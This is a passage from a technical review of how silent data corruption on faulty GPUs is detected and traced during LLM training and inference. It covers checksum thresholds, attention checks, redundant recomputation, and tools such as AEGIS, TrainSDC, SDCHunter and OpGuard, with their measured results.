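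Some of the 14 may have made no errors for the check to miss. In a separate test, Ma and colleagues compared each layer's output with that of a healthy machine, and three of the 15 nodes made no errors. That test used bfloat16, so it doesn't show how many errors the FP32 check could have found. But some of the machines were clearly faulty. On Node 11, an average of almost 3% of attention's output values were wrong.

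Ma and colleagues suggest that many errors were too small to distinguish from rounding error. On one node, the wrong values were at worst off by an average factor of 1,120, but a small error can produce a factor that large if the correct value is close to zero. If 0.001 becomes 1, the entry is 1,000 times too large, yet the row sum changes by only about 1.

Another possibility is that the check prevented some of the errors. Defective chips often fail under heavy load, and the extra work of checking left the chips less busy with multiplication.

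The errors may also have happened outside matrix multiplication. Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance and found that the units for complex mathematical functions failed more often than the Tensor Cores, which multiply matrices. One GPU miscalculated a remainder while preparing to look up tokens, and the program crashed when it tried to read an entry that didn't exist. A checksum on matrix multiplications wouldn't cover that calculation.

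### A measured threshold for bfloat16

In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Khosla (2026) measured how much the two row sums differ on a healthy chip. The test ran 20,000 bfloat16 multiplications of random matrices on a Tesla T4, an older Nvidia GPU, and produced about 80 million rows. Khosla divided the difference in each row by the sum of the absolute values of the products that went into it.

The aim was at most one false alarm per million multiplications. Each multiplication has 4,096 rows, so only about one healthy row in 4 billion may exceed the threshold. Eighty million rows are too few to observe such a rare event directly. Khosla therefore fitted a standard curve for extreme values to the largest differences and extended it, which gave a threshold of about 3.1 millionths. This assumes that the rows vary independently, which the data supported for moderately large differences but couldn't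 confirm for the most extreme ones.

Khosla then flipped one, two or four random bits in the finished products, using 200 samples for each combination:

| Bits flipped | Caught with 1 flip | With 2 flips | With 4 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| High exponent bits | 166 | 193 | 200 |
| Low exponent bits | 138 | 179 | 196 |
| Sign bit | 156 | 189 | 200 |
| High mantissa bits | 10 | 17 | 24 |
| Low mantissa bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |

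The check caught 304 of the 400 single exponent flips (76%), below the 90% target Khosla had set before collecting data. It caught none of the 600 samples with flips in the low mantissa bits.

The size of the threshold explains most of this pattern. For these matrices, it allows a row sum to be off by about 13, while a typical entry has a size of about 21. Flipping an entry's sign changes the sum by twice the entry's size, so the check detects the flip only if the entry is larger than about 6.6. Roughly three quarters of entries are that large, which is close to the 78% of sign flips that the check caught. An exponent flip can make an entry enormous, but it can also shrink it almost to zero, which changes the sum by no more than the entry's original size. A flip in the low mantissa bits changes an entry by at most about 3%, so even four such flips usually change the sum by much less than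 13.

An earlier version of the software added all the row sums together before comparing them, and it never caught a sign flip. Some exponent flips also produce infinite or invalid numbers, which a simple "greater than the threshold" test can miss. Until Khosla corrected this, the analysis missed up to 14% of flips in some groups.

Khosla introduced all the errors into finished results, using one chip and random matrices. A defect inside the multiplying circuits could produce different errors, so the percentages can't be used to predict how many real faults the check would catch. The threshold applies only to the hardware and software on which Khosla measured it.

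Gao and colleagues propose a threshold that adapts to the data, using the average, highest and lowest values in each row and one calibration for each type of chip. They saw no false alarms in 100,000 trials per setting, and the check caught every flip they tested in the four highest exponent bits. But it caught none of the flips in the third-lowest exponent bit with one kind of random data and large matrices. The two studies used different matrices and thresholds, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but in both the check found large changes and missed small ones.

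Even one false alarm per million multiplications could be a nuisance. A transformer with 32 layers and seven weight matrices in each performs 224 of these multiplications for each token it generates, so a false alarm would occur about once every 4,500 tokens. This is tolerable if the software only repeats the flagged multiplication, but not if each alarm takes a machine out of service.

### Checking attention as a whole

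The checksum works because matrix multiplication is linear, but attention also includes a nonlinear step, the softmax, between two matrix multiplications. The first multiplication combines query and key vectors into relevance scores. The softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the second multiplication applies the weights to the tokens' value vectors. Ordinary checksums cover the two multiplications separately and leave the softmax unchecked.

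Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos (2025), in *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers*, propose a single check for the whole operation. They append to each value vector the sum of its entries. Attention averages these sums with the same weights as the other entries, so the result should equal the sum of the output's entries. For example, with weights of 0.25 and 0.75 and value vectors (1, 3) and (5, 7), the output is (4, 6), which adds up to 10. The appended sums are 4 and 12, and their weighted average is also 10.

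Titopoulos and colleagues tested this on a design for a specialised attention chip, flipping one random bit per run. The check detected 97% to 99% of the faults and missed about 0.5% or fewer. In the remaining runs, the flip hit the checking circuit and caused a false alarm. The check added at most 5.3% to the chip's area and less than 1.9% to its energy use.

But in the published algorithm, both sides of the comparison use the same attention weights. Suppose a fault changes the weight 0.25 to 0.5. The output becomes (4.25, 6.75), which adds up to 11, and the weighted sum of the extra numbers is also 11. An error in the scores or the softmax should therefore go undetected, like a common-mode failure in two replicas. This is hard to square with the high detection rates, since some of the flips hit the circuits that store queries and the running totals for the softmax.

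### Checking only the sensitive layers

Checking only the layers where errors do the most harm also reduces the overhead. Huang and colleagues found that errors were more damaging in layers that shorten a vector than in layers that lengthen it. They did the most damage in the layer that shortens the vector again after the neurons have processed it. In one model, errors in the last such layer reduced accuracy on a yes-or-no reading test from 84% to 77%. Huang and colleagues think that lengthening a vector spreads an error over many numbers, while shortening it concentrates the error in a few.

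They therefore applied checksums only to layers that shorten a vector or keep its length the same. This prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss from injected faults while covering only about 31% of the matrix multiplication work. They estimated that share by counting arithmetic operations, so the saving in actual running time could differ.

### Checking only for impossible values

Checking each entry of C against an upper limit takes even less computation than comparing two sums. Each entry is the dot product of a row of A and a column of B, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its absolute value can't exceed the product of their lengths.

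In the earlier example, the longest row of A, (3, 4), has length 5, and the longest column of B, (6, 8), has length 10. No entry of C can be larger than 5 × 10 = 50, so 58 must be wrong. But the check wouldn't detect an error that changed 50 to 42, or 19 to 49.

The dot product equals the limit here only because (3, 4) and (6, 8) point in the same direction. For two random vectors of 4,096 numbers, the dot product is typically about 1/64 of the limit, so an entry could become many times larger without raising an alarm.

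The method nevertheless did well when Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*. They flipped 1 to 256 bits per run in four language models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using bfloat16. On average, the limits caught 99% as many faults as the checksum with Gao and colleagues' threshold, and neither method raised a false alarm. Checksums increased running time by about 6% to 13%, while the limits added less than 5%, and almost nothing in the larger models.

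The 99% is relative to the checksum, which missed many small errors. Altenbernd and colleagues suspect the checksum's threshold was also loose for these layers, which would explain why a much cruder method could match it.

The limits did much worse in the router of a mixture-of-experts model, which selects which of several alternative networks, called experts, will process each token. There, the limits caught only 55% as many faults as the checksum. Small errors matter more in the router because a slight change in its scores can send a token to a different expert.

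### When an undetected error changes the answer

Checksums mostly miss small errors. How much this matters depends on how those errors affect the model's output. In the tests by Altenbernd and colleagues, most injected faults had no effect on the text, but some undetected ones changed it, including flips in the lowest mantissa bits.

One reason is that language models reuse earlier results. To save time, a model stores the key and value vectors of earlier tokens in the KV cache. An error in the cache can affect every later token, and later checks won't find it because they treat the cached vectors as correct inputs. When Altenbernd and colleagues turned the cache off, so that the model recalculated these vectors for each new token, fewer undetected faults changed the text.

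They counted any difference in the text as a change, even if the answer was still correct. Ordinary rounding can also change the text, so changed text is weak evidence of harm. Huang and colleagues measured accuracy instead. On a science quiz, flipping bits in the stored cache reduced accuracy by less than 1 percentage point on average. But the effect varied greatly between layers. In one model, accuracy was 82.5% with faults in layer 8 and 73.3% with faults in layer 9.

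The effect of an error also depends on when it occurs. Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at every fourth token of the answer to a mathematics problem. Faults at most positions had almost no effect, but at two positions the model got the answer wrong up to 10% of the time. They suggest that these tokens were important to the reasoning, such as numbers used in the calculation.

Small errors can add up over many training steps. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) injected faults during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and found that even a fault that starts in one place can seriously corrupt pretraining. *TrainSDC* (2026) studies how to limit such damage.

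On the defective machines Ma and colleagues studied, the gradient was off by at most about 5% of its size in any single training step. Over time, the weights drifted away from those of a model trained on a healthy machine, but the two models' training loss, the usual measure of progress, was almost the same.

They also used the machines to fine-tune an existing model, Mistral-7B, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the resulting models were about as accurate as those trained on a healthy machine, and their answers differed from those models' answers no more than if the training data had been shuffled differently. The exception was Node 6, where two of the six models scored 0%, compared with 91% and 87% on the healthy machine. In at least one of these cases, the loss spiked too close to the end of training to recover.

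The checksum raised few or no alarms on Node 6. On Node 14, it often raised alarms, but all six models were fine. The checksum test was a separate run in a different number format, so the checksum might still have caught the errors that ruined the two models. But on this evidence, the number of alarms poorly predicts how much harm a machine will do. Ma and colleagues conclude that recomputing results may be the best way to detect silent corruption reliably.

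## Can repeating or comparing computations reveal a silent error?

The simplest way to recompute results, as Ma and colleagues suggest, is to run every operation twice and compare the outcomes. Engineers call this dual modular redundancy. Unlike a checksum on matrix multiplications, it covers every kind of operation, including softmax and normalization. It also needs no threshold if correct runs give identical bits, but it doubles the amount of calculation.

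### Running everything twice

In each training step, the model first processes some training text in the forward pass. In the backward pass, the software then works back through the layers, using the activations from the forward pass to calculate the gradients. Storing all those activations takes a lot of memory, so large training runs often discard most of them and recalculate them when the backward pass needs them.

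Training therefore already does much of the forward pass twice. *SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this repetition as the second run, so checking the forward pass requires little extra calculation. Training doesn't repeat the backward pass, so SpareTrain repeats it while the GPUs would otherwise be idle. GPUs often wait because each one usually holds only some of the model's layers and needs data from the others. SpareTrain saves an operation's inputs and repeats the operation during a later wait. If the saved inputs would take up too much memory, it repeats the shortest operations immediately.

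On up to 32 Nvidia H200 GPUs, SpareTrain had an overhead of 3% to 14% compared with unprotected training, and it ran 12% to 35% faster than plain duplication. In one of Park and colleagues' tests, unprotected training processed 138 tokens per second, plain duplication 100 and SpareTrain 129. Plain duplication didn't halve the speed, presumably because the time spent waiting for data doesn't double. SpareTrain would save less on a training run that keeps all its activations or rarely leaves its GPUs idle, because more of the duplicate computation would be extra work.

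Both runs must also be deterministic. This is easier to arrange in training than on a busy chatbot server, because in training the operator decides which texts to process together. But the software must still avoid routines that add numbers in a varying order, since these would cause false alarms on healthy GPUs.

### Does a faulty chip repeat its mistakes?

SpareTrain repeats calculations during each GPU's own idle time, so the same circuits may do both the original calculation and the repeat. If a defect always turned 50 into 58, both runs would give 58 and comparing them would not reveal the error.

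NVIDIA's *core.rerun_state_machine*, an optional part of its training software, repeats a training step on the same GPU when the result looks suspicious, for example because the loss has suddenly jumped. If the result changes, the software reports a transient error. If it stays the same, the software saves its state and repeats the step on a different GPU. A different result there indicates a persistent error, while the same result means the original calculation was correct and the suspicious result has some other cause, such as unusual training data. The software can repeat only the current step, so it can't find an error made in an earlier one.

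Evidence from the technology company ByteDance suggests that a defective chip's errors often don't recur when a computation is repeated. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe training a small model 50 times on a defective GPU with identical settings. Only one run went wrong. They traced the fault to a matrix multiplication and repeated it 920,000 times. The correct value was about −8.6 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. The errors occurred only when the numbers in the matrices were within certain ranges.

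This makes repetition more useful, because the second run will usually be correct. It also explains why defective GPUs can pass a stress test. Every fault that Lei and colleagues confirmed recurred on the same GPU, after a few seconds to several days. One GPU passed every test after a restart, but its fault returned a month later. Lei and colleagues call these faults permanent because the defect stays in the chip. In NVIDIA's terms, many would count as transient, because the result changes when the same GPU repeats the calculation.

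Their method may have influenced this finding. They confirmed errors mainly by comparing two calculations, apparently on the same GPU, so they would have missed an error that the GPU repeated exactly. However, a defect that always gives the same wrong answer is easier to find with ordinary tests before training.

Comparing results from different machines avoids the problem. Adept, an AI company, started the same deterministic training job on every node it had and waited for one to give a different result, which happened within 1,000 seconds. But the machines can't train a large model while they all run the same job, so this works better as an occasional test than as a permanent monitor.

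### A quick check first, a replay later

Lei and colleagues wanted to monitor training continuously without repeating all of it. Their system, AEGIS, works in four steps:

1. The software makes a quick check immediately after selected operations.
2. If a result looks wrong, it saves the small amount of data needed to examine the operation later.
3. When the GPU is next idle, or in a short period reserved at the end of each training step, the software repeats the suspicious calculation and compares the two results bit by bit.
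4. If they differ, AEGIS reports the GPU, so that the operators can remove it and restart training from the last saved copy of the model.

A false alarm in the quick check leads only to a short replay, so the threshold can be tight. AEGIS also adjusts the threshold, for instance by doubling it after an alarm and gradually lowering it if no more follow.

The quick check for matrix multiplication is the row checksum described earlier, which AEGIS calculates in FP32 before the chip rounds the results to bfloat16. Lei and colleagues injected errors about as large as the typical FP32 rounding difference. This checksum caught 98% of them, while a checksum calculated after rounding caught none and didn't catch every error until the errors were about 10,000 times larger.

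The replay usually covers only one row. For a product A × B = C, the software saves the row of A with the largest discrepancy and the matching row of C. B often contains the model's weights, which are already in memory, so the software can recalculate the row of C from the saved row of A.

AEGIS checks attention using the fact that each token's attention weights add up to 1. In the backward pass, attention divides the gradient of each token's output among the value vectors in proportion to these weights, so the shares must add up to the original gradient. If the weights are 0.25 and 0.75 and the gradient is (2, 4), the shares are (0.5, 1) and (1.5, 3), which add up to (2, 4). If a fault changes 0.25 to 0.5, they add up to (2.5, 5) instead. This comparison reveals the kind of error that the attention check by Titopoulos and colleagues should miss, but it wouldn't reveal wrong weights that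 still add up to 1.

AEGIS also compares calculations that training repeats anyway, as SpareTrain does. It keeps a short fingerprint of each result instead of the full result. Each bit of the fingerprint records whether the number of ones in the corresponding position is odd or even. A single flipped bit always changes the fingerprint, but two flips in the same position cancel out. If training repeats a whole chain of operations, AEGIS compares only the final results, since an error early in the chain normally changes them too.

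The fingerprints can also reveal errors outside the circuits that do the calculations. In one case, a number that the GPU had stored during the forward pass had a flipped bit when the backward pass read it. The memory's error-correcting code reported no error, but the fingerprints differed.

### What AEGIS found in 35 million GPU-hours

Lei and colleagues used AEGIS in ByteDance's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours. It slowed training by 0.86% and found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days, close to Google's estimate for Gemini. Thirteen of the incidents occurred in the first half of the period and five in the second, after operators had begun removing the faulty GPUs.

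Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure, such as an invalid loss. The other 15 could have gone unnoticed without AEGIS.

Fingerprints detected 12 incidents, and checksums, including the warnings based on them, detected the other six. Fingerprints cover more types of operation, and AEGIS calculated checksums for only a sample of multiplications to save time, so the higher count doesn't mean that fingerprints are better at detecting a given error. In tests on up to 1,024 GPUs without this sampling, the overhead was at most 2.6%.

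AEGIS also issues a warning if the checksum discrepancy on one worker is far larger than on the others, for instance a million times the 90th percentile across workers. It issued 21 such warnings, of which 11 came from GPUs with reproducible faults. Six came over a month from a single GPU whose fault no offline test could reproduce. Three came from different GPUs early in training, when unusual values are common, and may have been false alarms.

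Lei and colleagues also tested AEGIS on eight machines that had already produced silent errors, training a model ten times on each. AEGIS detected errors on all eight, although no single check did so. The manufacturer's diagnostic tests identified only two of the machines. The comparison is biased towards AEGIS because the machines had passed stress tests before joining the cluster, and ByteDance may have first discovered some of them using AEGIS.

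It's harder to tell how many errors AEGIS missed. Lei and colleagues looked for them by regularly repeating whole training jobs and investigating unexpected crashes. They found one more faulty GPU, whose error occurred in a part of the model that AEGIS didn't check. But a GPU that makes an error in one run out of 50 could easily pass several repeats, so there may have been other faulty GPUs.

Software bugs can cause a mismatch even when the hardware works. One alarm came from a bug that made a routine write to the wrong part of memory. The bug was worth finding, but replacing the GPU wouldn't have fixed it.

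### Why errors in queries and keys are hard to see

Errors that barely affect the loss at first can still do lasting damage. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues corrupted the results of different operations while training two small language models. They flipped bits in 100,000 numbers at a time, in 1% of the training steps, and compared the loss with that of healthy runs. In the forward pass, errors in the value vectors and the layers of neurons made the loss jump, but most of the effect faded as training continued. Errors in the queries and keys caused much smaller jumps, yet left the largest differences from the healthy runs at the end.

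The softmax can hide the size of an error in a key. Suppose a token's relevance scores for two earlier tokens are 2 and 1, which the softmax turns into weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. If an error in a key raises the second score to 1,000, the weights become 0 and 1. The output is then the second token's value vector, which has an ordinary size and so gives no sign of the error. But the more relevant token no longer contributes to the output, and the gradients will reflect that mistake.

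AEGIS's check on the attention weights could also miss this error, because the weights still add up to 1 if the forward and backward passes use the same wrong key.

Xia and colleagues therefore calculate all the queries and keys twice. They repeat the multiplication by the weight matrices, any normalization, and the step that encodes each token's position. They compare the results using two fingerprints, one of which also depends on each number's place in the list, so errors are less likely to cancel out. In their tests, this detected every error they injected into the queries and keys.

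### Comparing each worker with the median

Xia and colleagues check the rest of the forward pass by comparing workers with each other. In data-parallel training, every worker has the same weights but processes different text. Each layer should change the overall size of the residual stream by a similar amount on every worker, but the activations themselves differ, so comparing them bit by bit would be useless.

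They measure this change as

g = log(size after the step) − log(size before the step),

where the size is the root mean square of the numbers in the residual stream. They calculate g after the attention step and after the neuron step in four selected layers. Then they compare each worker's g with the median of the others. If five workers have values of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.14 and the sixth has 0.50, the sixth is 0.38 above the median of the other five. One faulty worker can hardly move the median, however extreme its value is. But if the same fault affected most of the workers, the median would be wrong as well.

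The alarm threshold depends on how much healthy workers normally differ. Xia and colleagues tried several settings on Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, two small language models, each trained from scratch on six GPUs. This table shows the results for the lowest threshold and for the one they chose, which was 2.5 times as high:

| Model | Threshold | False alarms in 200 healthy steps | Faults caught: 10 wrong numbers | Faults caught: 100,000 wrong numbers |
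|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Lowest | 33 | 48 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| Llama | Chosen | 0 | 17 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Qwen | Lowest | 17 | 7 of 48 | 32 of 48 |
| Qwen | Chosen | 0 | 7 of 48 | 32 of 48 |

With the chosen threshold, the median check missed most of the small faults. Lowering the threshold solved this for Llama, but then about one healthy step in six raised a false alarm. On Qwen, lowering the threshold only added false alarms.

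In longer tests with the chosen threshold, the complete system raised one false alarm in 1,628 healthy steps. The median check and the repeated query and key calculation together detected 43% of the small forward-pass faults on Llama and 41% on Qwen. They detected 86% of the largest faults on Llama and 78% on Qwen. Errors in the relevance scores and attention weights accounted for 29% of all misses. Corrupting more numbers didn't make these errors easier to detect.

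Despite these misses, the final training loss was almost the same as in a healthy run, partly because TrainSDC also makes errors in the gradients less harmful without detecting them. An exponent flip enlarges a number if the bit was 0 and shrinks it if the bit was 1. Gradients are usually tiny, so many of their exponent bits are 0. TrainSDC multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass, which makes every gradient larger and turns more of these bits into 1s. A flip is then more likely to shrink a gradient than to enlarge it. TrainSDC divides the gradients by 2¹⁵ before it changes the weights.

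For faults affecting ten numbers, this scaling alone reduced the difference in Llama's final loss from 0.017 to 0.0003. When faults affected 100,000 numbers, training worked only with all three protections. The complete system added 1.65% to the running time on Llama and 6.76% on Qwen.

Xia and colleagues stopped injecting errors when they repeated a step, so these tests cover only faults that don't return during the replay. That condition fits the intermittent faults at ByteDance reasonably well, but a GPU that makes errors more often could also corrupt the replay.

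### Monitoring the loss and the gradients

The loss and the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) are unreliable signals for deciding when to repeat a training step, although monitoring only them would be simpler. Both also jump in healthy runs, and some faults affect neither. According to *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026), permanent GPU faults can distort a model's weights without causing invalid numbers or an unusual loss.

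Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao propose a more specific signal in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*. They look at how much the software is about to change the weights. For each group of weights, they calculate the root mean square of the planned changes, and call the largest of these values R. They repeat the training step if

|Rₜ − Rₜ₋₁| > μ / (α√ΔG).

Here μ is the average step-to-step change in R early in training, α sets the sensitivity, and ΔG is how much the gradient norm has risen since the previous step. With α = 0.05 and ΔG = 1, R must change by more than 20μ to trigger a repeat. If ΔG is 100, a change of more than 2μ is enough. If the gradient norm doesn't rise, the threshold is infinite, so no change in R can trigger a repeat.

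The monitor also repeats any step in which the gradient norm is infinite or invalid. Training software usually limits large gradients by multiplying them by the largest allowed norm divided by their actual norm. If the actual norm is infinite, this factor is zero, and the software discards the whole gradient. In a distributed run, a fault on one GPU could waste the work of thousands of others for that step, though Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao used a single GPU and didn't test this.

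They tested the monitor on three models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights, injecting a fault about once every 100 steps. In the smallest model, the faults raised the final loss from 3.50 to 3.61, and the monitor brought it back to 3.50. The larger models also recovered completely, and monitoring added only about 1% to the running time. But the researchers deliberately chose very damaging faults, which are also the easiest to detect from the size of the updates. Like Xia and colleagues, they injected no faults while repeating a step.

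Xia and colleagues later compared their own system, TrainSDC, with a version of this monitor. When faults affected ten numbers, the monitor reduced the damage to Llama's final loss only from 0.017 to 0.011, while TrainSDC almost eliminated it. When faults affected 100,000 numbers, unprotected training broke down completely, but the monitor kept the final loss within about 0.005 of a healthy run, and TrainSDC kept it within 0.0006. Monitoring the updates therefore seems to work best against large faults.

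In this comparison, the monitor added about 12% to the running time, more than the 1% in the original tests. One reason may be that each GPU processed only 8 sequences of text per step, rather than the original 512, so the fixed time spent checking the updates made up a larger share of the total.

### Errors that every copy shares

Like a checksum, a repeated calculation can't reveal an error that was already in its inputs, such as a changed weight. But data-parallel workers should have identical copies of the weights after every update, so comparing the copies can reveal such an error. NVIDIA's *Megatron-LM to Megatron Bridge Guide* lists a setting that compares hashes (short fingerprints) of the weights across workers at regular intervals. If a faulty chip corrupts only its own copy, that copy's hash will differ from the others.

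Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao point out that comparing hashes of the workers' weights can miss an error in the gradients, because the workers average their gradients before updating the weights. Suppose four workers should each calculate a gradient of 1 for some weight, but a fault makes one of them return 101. The average is 26 instead of 1. All four workers then make the same wrong update, so their hashes still match. To catch the error, the software has to check each worker's gradient before averaging. After averaging, the workers' weights don't show which one made the mistake.

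## Can a silent error be traced to a device, a layer or a weight?

A silent error has usually passed through many other calculations, often on other machines, by the time anyone notices it. It may therefore be hard to tell where the error began from where it shows up.

Zheng and colleagues describe a crash at ByteDance that looked like a software bug. The job was training a mixture-of-experts model, in which the software counts how many tokens each expert will receive and later divides the tokens into groups of those sizes. Suppose there are four tokens, two for each of two experts. If a faulty chip changes one count from 2 to 3, the software will later try to divide four tokens into groups of 3 and 2, and stop with a "shape mismatch", an error that normally points to a programming mistake. But the line of code that failed was correct and ran correctly. The error had happened in an earlier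 operation, which raised no alarm. In such cases, engineers often spend days or weeks looking for a bug, and suspect the hardware only when they have ruled out everything else.

An error is easier to trace if it stays where it began. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) reports a case at Meta in which 32 neighbouring weights, out of 2 trillion, jumped by more than 10 million. Each server holds a known part of the model, so the engineers could trace the weights to the server that held them. Tracing took longer in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs, where invalid numbers and silent corruption caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced all of them to seven servers, but the investigations took between several hours and several days.

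### Looking for the first difference

Suppose two groups of machines run the same deterministic computation on the same input, and the software records a hash of the result after every step. The hashes match for steps 1 to 4 and differ from step 5 onwards. Both groups began step 5 with the same numbers but got different results, so one of them made an error in that step. That error alone may have caused the later differences.

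Recording a hash after every operation would make a large training run far too slow. Zheng and colleagues measured the cost of taking hashes at different points:

| Where the software takes hashes | Added running time | What the hashes can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Where GPUs exchange data | 4.3% | The GPU |
| After each layer | 36.6% | The GPU and, in some cases, the operation |
| After each operation | 683.9% | The GPU, the operation and the wrong array of numbers |

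Heavy monitoring can also hide the fault. Two defective GPUs produced errors less often when the software recorded intermediate results, probably because this changed the timing of the calculations. Ma and colleagues suspected that a similar effect explained why their checksums raised so few alarms.

Zheng and colleagues' system, SDCHunter, therefore searches in two phases. The search starts after a warning sign, such as a jump in the loss or an unexplained crash.

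1. **Finding the group.** SDCHunter divides the cluster into two halves, each with complete copies of the model, and gives both halves the same training data. The software takes hashes only where one GPU passes the results of its layers to the next, and compares them between the halves. The operators then remove the suspicious group and restart training on the remaining machines.
2. **Finding the GPU.** Away from the main job, the suspicious group and a healthy group repeat the step that went wrong. This time the software takes hashes of all the intermediate results, finds the first one that differs, and looks up which GPU produced it.

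A mismatch between two halves doesn't show which one is wrong, so if there is no majority, SDCHunter runs a third copy on spare machines and compares all three. The comparison would miss an error that occurred identically in all the copies, but independent hardware defects are unlikely to cause one.

Both phases require healthy machines to produce identical bits, so ByteDance makes its ordinary training runs deterministic too. A replay then uses the same operations in the same order as the original run. This includes the order in which GPUs add up their gradients, which could otherwise change when a network card fails. According to Zheng and colleagues, these restrictions changed the time per training step by less than 0.01% and reduced debugging time by 70%.

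### How well the search works

SDCHunter has handled 40 incidents at ByteDance. The affected job could usually resume within an hour, and finding the defective GPU afterwards took less than another hour, down from several days. In tests on 128 and 512 GPUs, monitoring increased running time by 1.1% to 3.9%, typically about 3%.

Replaying the original job matters because ordinary stress tests, which run generic calculations at full load, have missed more than 60% of defective GPUs at ByteDance. Many of the 23 defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied failed only with particular operations, number formats or input values. Testing new GPUs once isn't enough either, because only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment. About 40% appeared around a year later, which the researchers attribute to wear.

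SDCHunter reportedly found every confirmed defective GPU in its real-world evaluation, while the best stress test found 37.5%. This comparison may favour SDCHunter because it had already identified those GPUs in production. In a more informative test with artificial errors, SDCHunter detected 91% of the faults, after an average of three training steps, while monitoring the loss detected 16%, after an average of 127 steps.

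A short replay can still miss very rare faults. The proportion of replays that produced an error ranged from 100% on some GPUs to one in 100 million on others. The first phase repeats fewer than 100 training steps, so a GPU with the lowest error rate would almost certainly pass it. Finding that GPU must have taken either luck or much longer replays.

### Where two groups overlap

ByteRobust, an earlier ByteDance system, can find a faulty machine without comparing intermediate results. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how it divides the machines into groups twice. Each group runs a smaller version of the training job, and the problem returns in the group that contains the faulty machine. The second division mixes the machines differently, so the two groups in which the problem returns have only the faulty machine in common.

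Their example has 24 machines, numbered from 0 to 23. In the first round, each group contains four consecutive numbers. In the second, each group contains the numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 6. In this grid, the rows are the groups in the first round and the columns are the groups in the second:

| First round | Remainder 0 | Remainder 1 | Remainder 2 | Remainder 3 | Remainder 4 | Remainder 5 |
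|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0–3** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | | |
| **4–7** | 6 | 7 | | | 4 | 5 |
| **8–11** | | | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| **12–15** | 12 | **13** | 14 | 15 | | |
| **16–19** | 18 | 19 | | | 16 | 17 |
| **20–23** | | | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 |

If the problem returns in the group 12–15 and then in the group with remainder 1, machine 13 must be faulty. In general, machine x belongs to group ⌊x/m⌋ (x/m rounded down) in the first round and group x mod n in the second, where m is the number of machines in each first-round group and n is the number of groups. The answer is unique if m is no larger than n, because m consecutive numbers then all leave different remainders when divided by n.

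This works only if a single machine is faulty, which Wan and colleagues say is the usual case. If machines 13 and 18 were both faulty, the problem would return in two rows and two columns. These cross at machines 12, 13, 18 and 19, so two healthy machines would also be under suspicion.

The fault must also appear in both rounds. Lei and colleagues' defective GPU, which spoiled one training run out of 50, would show the fault in both rounds in only about one attempt in 2,500 if each round were as long as one of those runs. ByteRobust makes this harder by removing some of the model's layers for the replay, since the missing layers may be the ones that triggered the fault. Zheng and colleagues avoided using a smaller model for this reason.

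In 19 large training jobs, ByteRobust needed the two rounds of replay for only 1.23% of failures. It resolved most failures by simpler means, such as removing a machine with an obvious hardware problem, restarting the job or undoing a recent code change.

How precisely operators need to locate a fault depends partly on what they plan to do about it. When a job hangs, ByteRobust may remove a group of eight machines even though only one or two are faulty. Wan and colleagues accept this because their jobs use more than a thousand machines, and keeping the rest idle during a longer search would waste more computing time. Someone repairing the hardware needs a more precise location, but can look for it after training resumes.

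### Tracing an error to an operation

Identifying a machine doesn't explain the error, which may come from a software bug that affects every machine. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares a suspicious run with a reference run and looks for the first operation whose results differ. The reference run might use an older version of the software or a different routine for the same calculation.

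This choice of reference matters because a bug that always gives the same wrong answer is a common-mode failure, so detecting it requires a reference without the bug. A bug that depends on timing can make two runs differ even when they use the same code.

Two versions of the software may not perform exactly the same list of operations. One might combine two operations into one, or do them in a slightly different order. OpGuard therefore works in three steps:

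1. It runs both versions briefly to find operations that they have in common, such as attention or normalization.
2. During the full runs, it records fingerprints of the inputs and outputs of these operations. They are the same kind of odd-or-even fingerprint that Lei and colleagues use in AEGIS.
3. It matches the two lists, allowing for small gaps and changes of order. Then it finds the longest stretch from the beginning in which all the matched fingerprints agree, and reports the first mismatch after it.

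One of the bugs it found affected a training run on about a thousand GPUs. An unusual gradient norm set off an alarm after more than 3,000 steps, and engineers spent five days looking for the cause. The fault was in the routine that calculates gradients for the embedding table, which stores a vector for each token. Two parts of the routine sometimes wrote to the same memory location at the same time, corrupting a few numbers. The loss first differed from that of a correct run by only about 0.00001.

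OpGuard reduced the search to about 15 minutes, but it didn't identify the faulty routine directly. The early version used in this case didn't monitor that part of the backward pass, so it reported the next operation that read the corrupted table. The engineers needed a short experiment to confirm the source. If the software doesn't monitor every operation, the first difference it reports can come after the actual fault.

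A hardware fault in another job resembled the crash that Zheng and colleagues describe. A single wrong bit sent a token to the wrong expert, and the shape mismatch appeared about 30 operations later. Engineers needed 14 days to find the cause without OpGuard and about 30 minutes with it, most of which they spent confirming that the hardware was at fault.

Zhou and colleagues used OpGuard on 20 difficult failures at ByteDance, and it led engineers to the right area in all of them. For the 11 with good records, the search had taken four hours to 14 days by hand and took 5 to 30 minutes with OpGuard. The OpGuard times are the engineers' own estimates and exclude the time needed to rerun the job.

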